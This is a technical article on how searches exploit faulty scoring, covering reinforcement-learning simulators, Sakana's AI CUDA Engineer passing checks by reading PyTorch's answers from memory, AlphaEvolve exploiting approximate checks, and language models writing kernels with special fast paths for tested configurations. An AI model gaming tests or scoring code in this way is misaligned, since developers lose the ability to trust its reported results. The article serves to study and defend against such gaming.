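The schedules did much worse on HalfCheetah than they had during the search. Fixed settings from random search and Hyperband now beat the schedules from both population-based methods, although the schedules still did best on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the schedules did worse because a schedule involves so many choices that it becomes tailored to one run, and because the new agents started from different initial states. It probably also mattered that the winning agent had inherited networks and data from other agents, while a new agent following the same schedule inherits nothing.

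A developer who wants only the trained agent can ignore this problem, but one who publishes the schedule as a good way to train HalfCheetah agents would be reporting a score that other people can't reproduce. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend changing the settings during training when final performance matters most, and keeping them fixed when the configuration has to work again.

### Solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in

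Lambert and colleagues took the result as evidence that existing algorithms had untapped performance, since tuning alone had made one far better. They also thought it showed that the benchmark was becoming less useful. The best algorithms were already close to the limit of realistic behaviour in MuJoCo, and researchers had come to treat its scores as a substitute for real-world performance, which left progress "vulnerable to being gamed". They called for new simulators and harder tasks.

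In *OpenAI's o3*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert later described the cartwheel as over-optimization, which happens when the optimizer is too strong for the environment or reward it learns from. The tenfold gain is weak evidence that PETS had become ten times better at controlling robots. The smaller gain on Hopper, where Zhang and colleagues report no such exploit, is a better guide to how much performance the expert had missed.

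Whether the cartwheel counts as a success depends on what the simulator is for. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, argue that reinforcement-learning researchers often fail to say which of two goals they have. Some want to solve the simulator itself, for example to find the strongest Go player. Others use it as a stand-in for deployment, where an agent has to learn in a single environment that its developers can't copy or rewind. The two goals call for different rules:

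| | Solving the simulator | Standing in for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the environment | As many as are useful | One |
| Returning to a chosen state | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Failed configurations | Discarded at no cost | Their losses count |
| Typical measure | Return of the best policy found | Average return while learning |

Hyperparameter search breaks the rules in the right-hand column even when the algorithm follows them. It restarts the environment for every configuration and discards the results of the bad ones. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that this is still standard practice in research that is supposed to be about deployment. For HalfCheetah, 12,000 trials of 50 seconds come to about a week of continuous movement, and a real robot would have risked damage with every fall.

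Zhang and colleagues also report their re-runs in a way that suits the first goal better. Their curves show the highest average return reached so far, so a curve stays level if the agents later get worse. That is reasonable for someone who can save the best agent and reuse it, but it would mislead someone who needs an agent to keep performing while it learns.

By this standard, the cartwheel is a good solution to HalfCheetah but a poor sign of how PETS would control a walking machine. The distinction doesn't settle how to judge the overflow, however. Vandergrift and colleagues' examples of solving a simulator include an engineer who looks for the best controller for a simulated wastewater plant to assess the plant's design. A controller that relied on a numerical fault would still mislead that engineer. Go is defined entirely by its rules, so the program has no outside process to misrepresent.

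A physical robot offers some protection, because many exploits stop working outside the simulator. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an earlier Interconnects essay by Lambert, makes this point and adds that software agents have no such barrier when they act in the same digital world where they learned. Even for a robot, the protection comes only after the developer has chosen a candidate and may have discarded better ones whose scores didn't depend on exploits.

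### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

Luck with random seeds is also a problem in reinforcement learning, as it was for the solver Saps. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured it by tuning on one set of seeds and testing the chosen configuration on 10 others. In one task, Acrobot, an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. The table shows the average cost (lower is better) for random search and for DEHB, a method that combines evolutionary search with Hyperband.

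| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With up to five tuning seeds, DEHB scores slightly better than random search on those seeds but much worse on new ones. These scores are averages over only five searches, and some vary widely, but the gap is too large to ignore. DEHB was the most consistent method in Eimer and colleagues' larger experiments on simulated robots and video games, so it isn't a bad method in general.

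Using more tuning seeds helped random search but not DEHB on this task. Across all their experiments, Eimer and colleagues found that using more than three seeds generally made test results worse, and they suggest that the extra seeds make the search harder. PB2, a variant of population-based training, had some of the largest gaps between tuning and test results. On a single-pendulum task, its score, where lower is better, rose from 78 on one tuning seed to 841 on new seeds.

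They recommend that researchers set aside test seeds before tuning, run the search only on the tuning seeds, and report the winning settings' results on the test seeds. Competing algorithms should get the same tuning budget and test seeds. Otherwise a researcher might compare a new method on the seeds used to select its settings with an older method on seeds that weren't used to tune it.

This protocol accounts for luck, but it would not have caught the problems in HalfCheetah, because every seed used the same reward and simulator. When Zhang and colleagues trained new agents with new seeds, some evaluations overflowed again.

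### A language model tunes HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah is still used to test automated tuning. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent called ReASearch a training script for the task and let it decide what to try next. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could rewrite the script as well as change its settings. Each experiment had 10 minutes of training time, and the score was the average return over 10 evaluation episodes.

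The original script had a return of 1,537. ReASearch raised this to 5,267, compared with 3,986 for the coding tool Claude Code with the same model and total time. These are averages over three searches. ReASearch could also rule out ideas without a full experiment. It considered a popular technique that replays the most informative experiences more often, but dropped it after timing the sampling step and finding it 133 times slower than the ordinary version. Claude Code tried the technique, and the experiment ran out of time.

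The reported returns are the best from each search, so they probably include some luck. A return of 5,267 corresponds to about 5 metres per second, far below the speeds that broke the simulator in 2021. A developer can't tell from the return alone whether the robot was running or tumbling, but could find out by watching a recording.

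## Episodes with no time limit

HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so an agent could get an implausibly high return only by moving implausibly fast. In many other tasks, the agent earns points at every step until it fails, which ends the episode. If a fault prevents the episode from ending, the return grows for as long as the program runs, and one such episode can outweigh all the others in a search.

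### How an episode ends

In Cart-pole, a standard exercise, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent earns one point per step, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far, so the return equals the number of steps.

Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, distinguish two ways for an episode to end. Termination depends on the state of the task, for example when a pole the agent is balancing has fallen. Truncation happens when the episode reaches a step limit, whatever the state of the task. If a race terminates at the finish line, a simulated driver can cross the line on course for a crash, because nothing after the line counts. If the race is truncated there instead, the driver learns to drive as though the race would continue.

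In theory, discounting usually limits the return. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) defines the return as the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, an endless Cart-pole episode has a return of 100. But developers often score a finished agent by its undiscounted total reward, which has no upper limit unless the episode is certain to end.

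### Returns without a ceiling

Suppose that 200 candidates are equally good, that the pole has a 1% chance of falling at each step, and that the developer runs one episode with each candidate. The mean return is 100, and the standard deviation is almost the same. With 200 poles standing, the first falls after about 100/200 of a step on average, the next after a further 100/199, and so on until the last pole, which stays up for another 100 steps. The best return therefore averages about

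100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200) ≈ 588

If the noise were normal with the same mean and spread, the best would average about 375, and each doubling of the number of candidates would add less than the one before. Here, each doubling adds another 69 points.

Thiery and Scherrer (2009) explain in *Building Controllers for Tetris* that the height of the pile in Tetris wanders up and down until it hits the top, and that the time this takes roughly follows the same distribution as the length of Cart-pole episodes. The standard deviation of a program's score is therefore about equal to its mean, so the average of 100 games is uncertain by about 20% either way, however good the program is.

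Small details of how the game ends also have large effects. One program averaged 850,000 completed lines when it could choose moves that immediately lost the game, and 5.2 million when it avoided them wherever possible. Ending the game one row lower cut the 5.2 million to 2.5 million.

Noise on this scale doesn't necessarily ruin a search. *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross-Entropy* (Thiery and Scherrer, 2009) describes an automatic tuner that scored 100 programs per round on a single game each and based the next round on the average settings of the best ten. Playing more games per program reduced the number of rounds needed but did not lead to better programs. Averaging the settings of ten programs presumably cancels much of the effect of luck in their scores.

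A mathematician proved in 1997 that a Tetris game is certain to end eventually, but an episode in a faulty simulator may never end. Suppose some configurations make the Cart-pole agent push so hard that the pole's angle overflows into an invalid value. The program ends the episode if the angle exceeds a limit, but that comparison is never true for an invalid value. The agent then collects a point per step until someone stops the program, say after 100,000 steps.

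If this happens in one episode out of ten, the candidate's average is (9 × 100 + 100,000)/10 = 10,090. The best of 200 sound candidates, with ten episodes each, would average about 210. If a share *q* of a candidate's episodes loop, its long-run average is 100 + 99,900*q*, so a fault in one episode in a thousand roughly doubles it. Errors like this are a practical example of the heavy tails that make strict selection useless.

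### How Bayesian optimization settles on the bug

The looping Cart-pole agent is a hypothetical example, but it illustrates the arithmetic of a guided search. Suppose that after 20 trials, 19 configurations have scored about 100 and one has scored 10,090.

1. **The program rescales the scores.** Many programs subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which are now about 600 and 2,177. The buggy score becomes 4.36 and all the others become about −0.23. A difference of 60 points between two sound configurations shrinks to 0.03, so the model can barely detect it.

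2. **The model fits a peak.** The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations have similar scores. In a common version, the correlation between two configurations at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²/2*ℓ*²), where the length scale *ℓ* sets how quickly similarity fades. If the other trials are far away and the model assumes little noise, it predicts 600 + 9,490 × correlation. This is 10,090 at the bug, about 6,360 one length scale away, and 600 far from every trial.

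3. **The acquisition function chooses a neighbour.** Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Bayesian Optimization With Censored Response Data*, give the standard formula for expected improvement. For a score to maximize, it is σ[*u*Φ(*u*) + φ(*u*)], where σ is the model's uncertainty, *u* is the predicted score minus the best score so far, divided by σ, and Φ and φ are the normal distribution and its density. A quarter of a length scale from the bug, the expected improvement is about 99 points. Far from every trial, it is about 0.003.

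4. **The next trial can raise the peak.** If a tenth of the episodes loop at the neighbouring configuration too, there is a 65% chance that at least one of its ten episodes does. There is a 26% chance of two or more, which would give an average of at least 20,080 and a new incumbent. Because the average rises in proportion to *q*, the search climbs toward configurations where termination fails most often.

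5. **The bug uses up the budget.** A search of 200 sound candidates with ten episodes each takes about 200,000 steps. Two looping episodes take as many.

Another popular rule picks the configuration with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted score plus *b* times the uncertainty. In this example, even a large *b* can't send the search away from the bug, because the highest bound near the bug is √(19 + *b*²) in rescaled units, and the bound far from every trial is only *b*.

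If the score of 10,090 came from a one-time accident, such as a corrupted log file, neighbouring trials would score about 100 and the search would soon move on. But 10,090 would still be the best score recorded when the search ended.

### Endless points in Qbert

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes a real search that found a similar bug. The search was an inner loop, because it searched over the weights of a neural network that plays Atari games, but it also scored and selected many candidates. In each round, it made 798 altered copies of the network, played one episode with each, and combined the best 50 into the network for the next round.

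In one of three runs on the game Qbert, the resulting agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The platforms blinked and the agent gained points rapidly, reaching almost a million by the 25,000-step limit.

The trick did not always work. The final network scored low in 22 of 30 test episodes, but its average was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight scores near a million and 22 of a few thousand would produce roughly these figures. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so a developer who kept the best run would have kept the one that exploited the bug.

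The search used only the candidates' ranks. Its weighting formula gives the top candidate about 8% of the change to the network, whether it scored 20,000 or a million. Ranking therefore limits the damage from one freak episode, which a Gaussian process fitted to raw scores does not. But once 50 of the 798 candidates trigger a bug that inflates their scores, they take all 50 places in the update.

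### Time limits on Atari

A time limit can largely determine a score even without a bug. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that good agents never die in easy games such as Atlantis, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Several leading algorithms had nearly identical scores on Atlantis because they all reached the limit. The highest published score, about 2.3 million, was almost certainly wrong, because no agent could plausibly earn that much in 30 minutes.

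They therefore recommended removing the limit, but doing so exposed a bug in the emulator. BattleZone regularly got stuck, and more than 20 hours of random moves neither ended the game nor earned a point. A single endless episode without reward can spoil an agent's training, although a search for the highest score would never select it. They solved this by stopping an episode after five minutes without reward, with an overall limit of 100 hours.

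That rule would not stop the Cart-pole loop or the Qbert bug, because the agent keeps earning reward in both. It would not stop ordinary gameplay loops either. In Bank Heist, an agent learned to collect the same reappearing bonus until time ran out.

The emulator also had a fault that subtracted a million from an agent's Asterix score when it reached a million, so a nearly perfect agent could end with a lower score than a mediocre one.

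A very long episode can also be a real success. An agent trained by Toromanoff and colleagues was still scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, the one-legged robot, in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. A harness that treats every endless episode as an error would reject such agents.

### Dropping, capping and other ways to score

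The table shows the long-run scores of four Cart-pole agents under several scoring rules. Rules with a step limit use 1,000 steps. The agents are a sound agent, one that loops in a tenth of its episodes, one that always loops, and a better agent that balances ten times as long as the sound one.

| Scoring rule | Sound agent | Loops in 10% | Always loops | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, stopped by hand at 100,000 steps | 100 | 10,090 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
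| Drop episodes that reach the limit | 100 | 100 | No score | 418 |
| Stop at the limit and keep the points | 100 | 190 | 1,000 | 632 |
| Median, stopped by hand at 100,000 steps | 69 | 81 | 100,000 | 693 |
| Always run 1,000 steps, setting the pole upright after each fall | 990 | 991 | 1,000 | 999 |

Dropping long episodes removes the benefit of an occasional loop, but it also discards the better agent's best episodes. An agent that never lets the pole fall would have no score.

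Keeping the points earned up to the limit reduces the benefit of looping in one episode out of ten from 9,990 points to 90. The looping candidate then scores 190, below the roughly 210 that the luckiest of 200 sound candidates would get. But an agent that always loops gets 1,000, the highest possible score, so a sound agent can at best tie.

A search can also record a stopped run as a lower bound instead of an exact score. Hutter and colleagues did this when they used SMAC to tune solvers for speed. Their model predicted running times more accurately this way than when they dropped the stopped runs or treated the cutoff as the exact time. In all seven of their tests, SMAC found faster configurations when it stopped slow runs early and used these bounds, and the gain was statistically significant in four. When the goal is speed, a long run is bad, so the bound steers the search away from that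 configuration. With returns, the same method would steer the search toward looping configurations, because the model would treat their true returns as probably even higher than the recorded bounds.

The median hardly changes when a tenth of the episodes loop. In the Qbert tests, the median would have been one of the low scores. But it jumps to the maximum once more than half the episodes loop, and it doesn't reflect real failures that occur in fewer than half of them. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer the median for a related purpose, summarizing results over many games, because a few games with huge scores can dominate the mean. When they removed a 5-minute limit, the median score of an agent called Rainbow rose from 2.35% to 2.83% of the human world record, while the mean rose from 14.9% to 24.5%.

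### Fixed horizons and timeout counts

The last row of the table is a fixed horizon, in which every episode has the same length and the agent loses a point for each fall. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) uses a continuous version of Cart-pole that works this way and scores the agent by the share of recent steps on which it kept the pole up, so the score can't exceed 1. Over 1,000 steps, the sound agent scores 990 with a standard deviation of about 3. One loop in ten episodes raises the ten-episode average by one point, which is about one standard deviation of that average.

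A similar change helped in Tetris. Thiery and Scherrer won a 2008 competition that counted points over a fixed number of moves, where losing only emptied the board. They report that this measure varied much less than the score of a full game.

But a fixed horizon has to be long enough. When Mesbahi and colleagues tuned an agent on only the first 100,000 of 10 million steps, the settings they chose did poorly later on. Agents can also exploit knowing when an episode will end. Pardo and colleagues gave the hopping robot the remaining time as an input, and it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment for extra distance, though it would have fallen if the episode had continued.

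The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, recommends fixed horizons for a different reason. The rule that ends an episode can reveal the goal. In Cart-pole, a method that learns only that rewards are positive will try to prolong the episode, which is enough to solve the task. This makes comparisons between methods misleading, so by default the library does not allow several algorithms to be trained on tasks whose episodes vary in length.

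Reporting timeouts separately takes little work and keeps an average from hiding the problem. A report might state that nine episodes ended after an average of 100 steps and that one reached the limit. The number of timeouts doesn't distinguish a perfect agent from one that always loops, because both reach the limit every time, but the developer can use it to decide which recordings to watch. For the overflow in this example, the harness could also check for invalid values at every step and end the episode as a failure if it finds one.

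### Bayesian optimization that resists outliers

A more robust statistical model might keep one enormous score from misdirecting the search. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) prove that a single large enough error can move an ordinary Gaussian process's predictions arbitrarily far from the truth. Earlier methods with guarantees assume a limit on the total size of the errors, so one large enough error can make them fail too. Ezzerg and colleagues instead assume a limit on the number of wrong scores and allow each error to be any size.

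Their model gives full weight to any score within a distance *L* of an expected value. Beyond that, it gives a score less weight the further out it is, by multiplying the score's assumed noise variance by 1 + (excess/*c*)², where the excess is the distance beyond *L* and *c* is a constant.

For the Cart-pole search, suppose the expected score is 100, true differences of about 50 points are normal under the model, and the noise is 32 points. With *L* = 150 and *c* = 32, a single trial changes the prediction for the same configuration as follows.

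| Score | Possible cause | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,090 | One unlimited loop in ten episodes | +7,090 | +0.3 |
| 1,000 | An agent ten times better | +640 | +4 |
| 190 | One loop in ten, stopped at 1,000 steps | +64 | +64 |

The robust model almost eliminates the effect of the bug, but it also discounts a real breakthrough. A time limit can prevent an outlier-robust model from discounting a flawed score. If the harness stops episodes at 1,000 steps, the flawed score falls within the trusted range and counts in full.

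Ezzerg and colleagues measure a search by its regret, the total shortfall of its trials from the best configuration. They guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, *T*, with up to on the order of *T*^(1/4) wrong scores if the expected value is fixed, or *T*^(1/7) if the model updates it from the data. Ignoring constants, these limits are about four and two wrong scores in 200 trials. Their experiments suggest that the methods can tolerate on the order of *T*^(1/3), or about six in 200 trials. When no scores are wrong, the guarantee matches that of the standard method.

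These limits suit accidents such as a contaminated dish or a failed sensor, which can affect any configuration and usually disappear on a rerun. A bug tied to particular settings repeatedly affects trials that use those settings. Even if only 1% of trials hit the bug, the number of affected trials grows in proportion to *T* and eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of *T*^(1/4). A guided search that returns to those settings will exceed the limit much sooner.

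The robust model also discounts buggy scores less when they are repeated. In the example, 100 buggy scores at the same configuration raise its prediction by about 26 points instead of 0.3, because the model treats each one as separate evidence. Methods that spot outliers by comparing a score with its neighbours have a similar weakness, since a recurring bug inflates the neighbouring scores too.

For a bug as extreme as the unlimited loop, the robust model would probably still send few trials back to the affected region. But it changes only the predictions, not the recorded scores, so a developer who uses it to guide the search and then keeps the candidate with the highest raw score will keep the looping agent.

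## Evolutionary program search that exploits its scoring code

In an evolutionary program search, a language model rewrites the program itself, whereas most of the searches described so far change only the settings of a fixed program. Rewriting the program lets the search find better algorithms, but it also lets candidate programs exploit the scoring code in ways that no change of settings could.

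### How the loop works

The search starts from a working program and repeats four steps:

1. The harness selects some of the best programs so far and puts them into a prompt, often with their scores and error messages.
2. A language model writes altered versions.
3. The harness runs each new program, checks its output and computes its score.
4. Programs with good scores join the pool that supplies the next prompts.

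A search over numerical settings reaches only the combinations that the developer allowed for. All configurations of the solver Riss, for example, run the same code. A language model can replace the algorithm altogether, and it has learned from a lot of code that people wrote for similar problems.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve, a program search from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. They explain its advantage with the task of linking 50 points by as many lines as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four lines. An ordinary search adds or removes one line at a time, while AlphaEvolve can alter short programs that generate whole networks. A short program can describe the best network because it is highly regular, but many of the messy networks where an ordinary search gets stuck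 have no short description.

On most of the problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for constructions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and could try millions in that time. A thousand programs that each tried a million constructions would try a billion in total. If a scoring flaw affected one construction in 100 million at random, the search would almost certainly try at least one that was affected.

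### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. Neural networks spend most of their running time in kernels, so faster ones save a lot of money. The system took operations from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and evolved replacements in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Sakana claimed its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch.

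The technical report *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used 250 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. The harness compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both. The best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. The median over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times. Most results were more modest than the largest claims, which came from a few operations with speedups of 50 times or more.

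*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that Sakana had already caught and discarded some kernels that reused the results of an earlier PyTorch run. Within days of the announcement, outside programmers found the same fault in some of the published kernels, which passed the correctness check by using PyTorch's answer, still in memory, instead of computing their own. One kernel with a listed speedup of 150 times was actually about three times slower than PyTorch.

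Sakana confirmed that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", apologised, and promised a revised paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia article, quotes Ha's estimate that the real improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

Noise can't explain these results, because the kernels would have passed the same check on every rerun.

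### The revised benchmark

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Their updated search achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks. When they excluded tasks with exploitable faults, the average fell to 1.49.

The researchers' filters removed close to 90 of the 200 tasks. Some tasks had outputs so close to zero that a wrong answer could fall within the allowed rounding error. In others, the output hardly changed when the input did, so a kernel could pass by returning a constant. The most common problem was an inefficient PyTorch reference. The researchers used a language model to help identify these, so the exact number of faulty tasks depends partly on how the model classified the references.

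Two of the paper's examples show how a kernel can get a huge speedup with correct answers:

- **Diagonal matrices, 51 times faster.** Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each row of the other matrix by one number. The reference carried out a full matrix multiplication, most of which consisted of multiplying by zero.
- **A constant answer, 124 times faster.** Near its end, the task applied a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The list had only one entry, so the softmax always gave 1, and the kernel could ignore the expensive calculation before it.

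Any competent programmer could have made the first improvement. The score mainly reflected how bad the reference was, so an engineer who already used a sensible version would gain little. The second task didn't require the calculation it was supposed to test.

A few such results can greatly raise an average. Over 200 tasks, speedups of 124 and 51 on two tasks raise the average by about 0.86 compared with no speedup on either. If the 3.13 figure includes both kernels, they account for about 40% of the total improvement. *AdaExplore* (2026), a paper on another kernel search, caps every speedup at 10 to limit this effect. With that cap, the two kernels would add only 0.09. But the cap changes only the average, and a kernel that reaches the cap by exploiting a flaw still ranks at least as high as every other kernel for its task.

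Lange and colleagues built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel on several input shapes and starting values and times it in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, the calculation needed to train neural networks. The best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, but their speedup was smaller in the backward pass.

These speedups still came from optimizing each kernel for a single input shape. When Lange and colleagues tried other shapes, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while the kernel for a more complex neural network block kept its advantage. The new benchmark therefore checks correctness more widely than the search checks speed.

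They also used language models to screen kernels before testing them on a GPU. Three specialised verifiers checked for compilation errors, memory errors and numerical errors, with accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73% on balanced sets of 30 kernels each. With screening, the share of working forward-pass kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. Screening saves GPU time but would be a weak defence by itself. If a verifier independently missed one faulty kernel in five, at least one of 20 faulty kernels would get through 99% of the time. The search would then favour that kernel if its fault raised its score.

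### Approximate checks in mathematics

The AlphaEvolve project's harness did check the constructions, but often only approximately, because computers round numbers and can test a condition at only finitely many points. If a function must be positive everywhere, for example, a harness that samples it at a thousand points will miss a dip below zero between two of them. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited such gaps, and they call this a "cheating phenomenon".

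AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring code on the first problem it was given. The task was to find a function whose smallest overlap with a shifted copy of itself, across all shifts between 0 and 1, is as large as possible relative to the square of the function's total area. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated the overlaps numerically. The search always ended up with highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the estimate was wrong for them.

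Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps. The overlap between such a function and its shifted copy changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps, so the harness could find the smallest overlap exactly by checking a finite number of shifts.

#### A curve below the possible minimum

Another problem is to find the fewest triangles a graph can have if it contains a given share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs. The harness plotted each graph's share of possible triangles against its share of possible edges, joined the points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area under the line.

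The true minimum is already known, and its curve bulges upward between certain points. A straight line between two such points runs below the curve, through combinations that no graph can achieve. AlphaEvolve proposed only real graphs, but the harness wrongly joined them with straight lines. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that these lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which gave a smaller area than the true minimum allows.

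The researchers replaced the lines with bounds that hold for every graph. Removing edges can't create triangles, so a graph with *t* of the possible triangles proves that the minimum is at most *t* for any smaller share of edges. In the other direction, each new edge of a graph with *n* points creates at most *n* − 2 triangles. Adding a share *e* of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible edges therefore creates at most

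*e* × *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2

triangles, which is 3*e* times the number of possible triangles, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6. The harness now applies both bounds to every point, so the limit that a point sets stays level on its left and climbs three units per unit of edge share on its right. The score is the area below all these limits. This area can never be smaller than the true one, and AlphaEvolve's results converged to the correct curve.

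#### Nearly equal distances

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. In a counterexample, every vertex would have four others at the same distance from it. Scoring code that uses rounded numbers can only test whether those distances are nearly equal, and a polygon can pass that test just because its vertices are crowded together.

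Georgiev and colleagues fixed the polygon's overall width at 1 and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. The square probably matters because when four vertices lie in a nearly straight row, their distances from a vertex about 1 away, at right angles to the row, differ by roughly the square of their spacing. With a spacing of 0.001, the difference is about a millionth, but dividing by 0.001² raises the error to about 1. After this change, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

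The researchers also expected trouble when they asked for infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch each other. Almost parallel cylinders can touch extremely far away, where rounding errors are large, so the harness required every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100. AlphaEvolve reduced the total squared error to about 10⁻²³ in two hours with seven cylinders, but got no lower than 0.003 with eight. In a search for sets of points without certain convex polygons, the harness rejected any set with two points too close together or three points almost in a line.

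These restrictions can also exclude valid answers. To count exactly how many points lie on each line, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements of points and lines can't meet these conditions, so the search could not have found them.

The errors in the overlap and triangle problems were easy to notice because theorems ruled out the scores. On an open problem without a known limit, a false record might look like a discovery until someone checked the construction exactly.

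### Kernels that fit the test configurations

A kernel can also compute its own answers correctly and still score well only because of the particular configurations in the test. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often this happens when a search selects only for performance on a few known configurations.

The study covered 22 tasks for Apple graphics processors, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each ran searches of 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model saw the incumbent and the results of the latest test, and wrote one new kernel. The new kernel became the incumbent only if its score was higher. On a typical task with three configurations, the score was

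**(f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3)**

where each f is the kernel's speed in one configuration as a fraction of the hardware's limit. Any wrong answer reduced the score to zero. The task descriptions required kernels that work in general, and nobody told the models to exploit the test.

After each search, Gallego ran the final kernel once on a held-out configuration, such as a new problem size or a different distribution of data. Of the 65 completed searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the search's own configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of these 53 kernels (30%) fell short of that 5% speedup. With only 53 cases, sampling error alone makes any rate from about 20% to 44% plausible.

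Timing noise can't explain most of the failures. Repeated measurements of the same kernel usually varied by less than 1%, though on one task they varied by about 10%.

#### Four ways to fail

Gallego sorted the faults into four modes. The table gives an example of each, with speeds relative to the starting kernel.

| Mode | Example | Speed during search | Held-out speed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
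| A. Tuned for the tested configurations, slow on others | GPT-5.5, Fourier transform | 2.95 | 0.23 | 9 |
| B. Wrong answers in code that the search never ran | Gemini, lookup proof | 36.5 | Wrong answer | 2 |
| C. Special code for a held-out configuration that the task description revealed | Gemini, hash function | 10.4 | 15.7 | 4, all passed |
| D. A method suited to the tested data or sizes | Gemini, sorting points into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 | 3 |

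The remaining two failures were benign because both the starting kernel and the improved one already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, leaving no room for a speedup.

In a clear case of mode A, every configuration tested during the search used polynomials of degree 2. Opus wrote a fast path for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes, and left a slower general path for everything else. The kernel reached 8.14 times its original speed during the search but only 0.90 times on the held-out configuration, which used degree 3. The task description had prohibited hard-coding such values. Opus followed the literal wording of this rule, since the kernel read the degree at run time and then chose a path.

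Another kernel by Opus overfit the tested configurations without checking for any of them. It used a faster multiplication routine that needs more of the processor's fast local storage. The tested configurations used the routine three times per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The held-out configuration used it 15 times per thread, which exhausted the storage and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original.

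In mode B, the search could not detect the error. Gemini's kernel for the lookup proof contained a slightly wrong constant that affected only the held-out number system. *Metal-Sci* (2026), Gallego's earlier paper on the scientific tasks, describes a similar failure in a statistical sampler. Opus's kernel had separate code for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and failed with 24. Gemini made the same optimization but kept a general version for other dimensions, and its kernel worked.

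The averaging formula caused one of the failures in mode D. Opus's kernel for simulating a magnet was 4% slower than the original on the two larger grids in the search, but its overall score was 1.13 times the original's, so it must have been 1.13³/0.96² ≈ 1.57 times as fast on the smallest grid. It was also slower than the original on the held-out grid, which was fairly large.

#### Gaming and ordinary overfitting

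Gallego counts modes A to C as gaming, because the kernel's behaviour depends on which configuration it is running. Mode D is ordinary overfitting, because the method is general but happens to suit the tested data. By this division, 11 of the 16 failures were gaming, three were overfitting and two were benign. The paper elsewhere describes the 30% as a measure of gaming, which is too high by its own count, although the figure also leaves out the four kernels in mode C because they passed.

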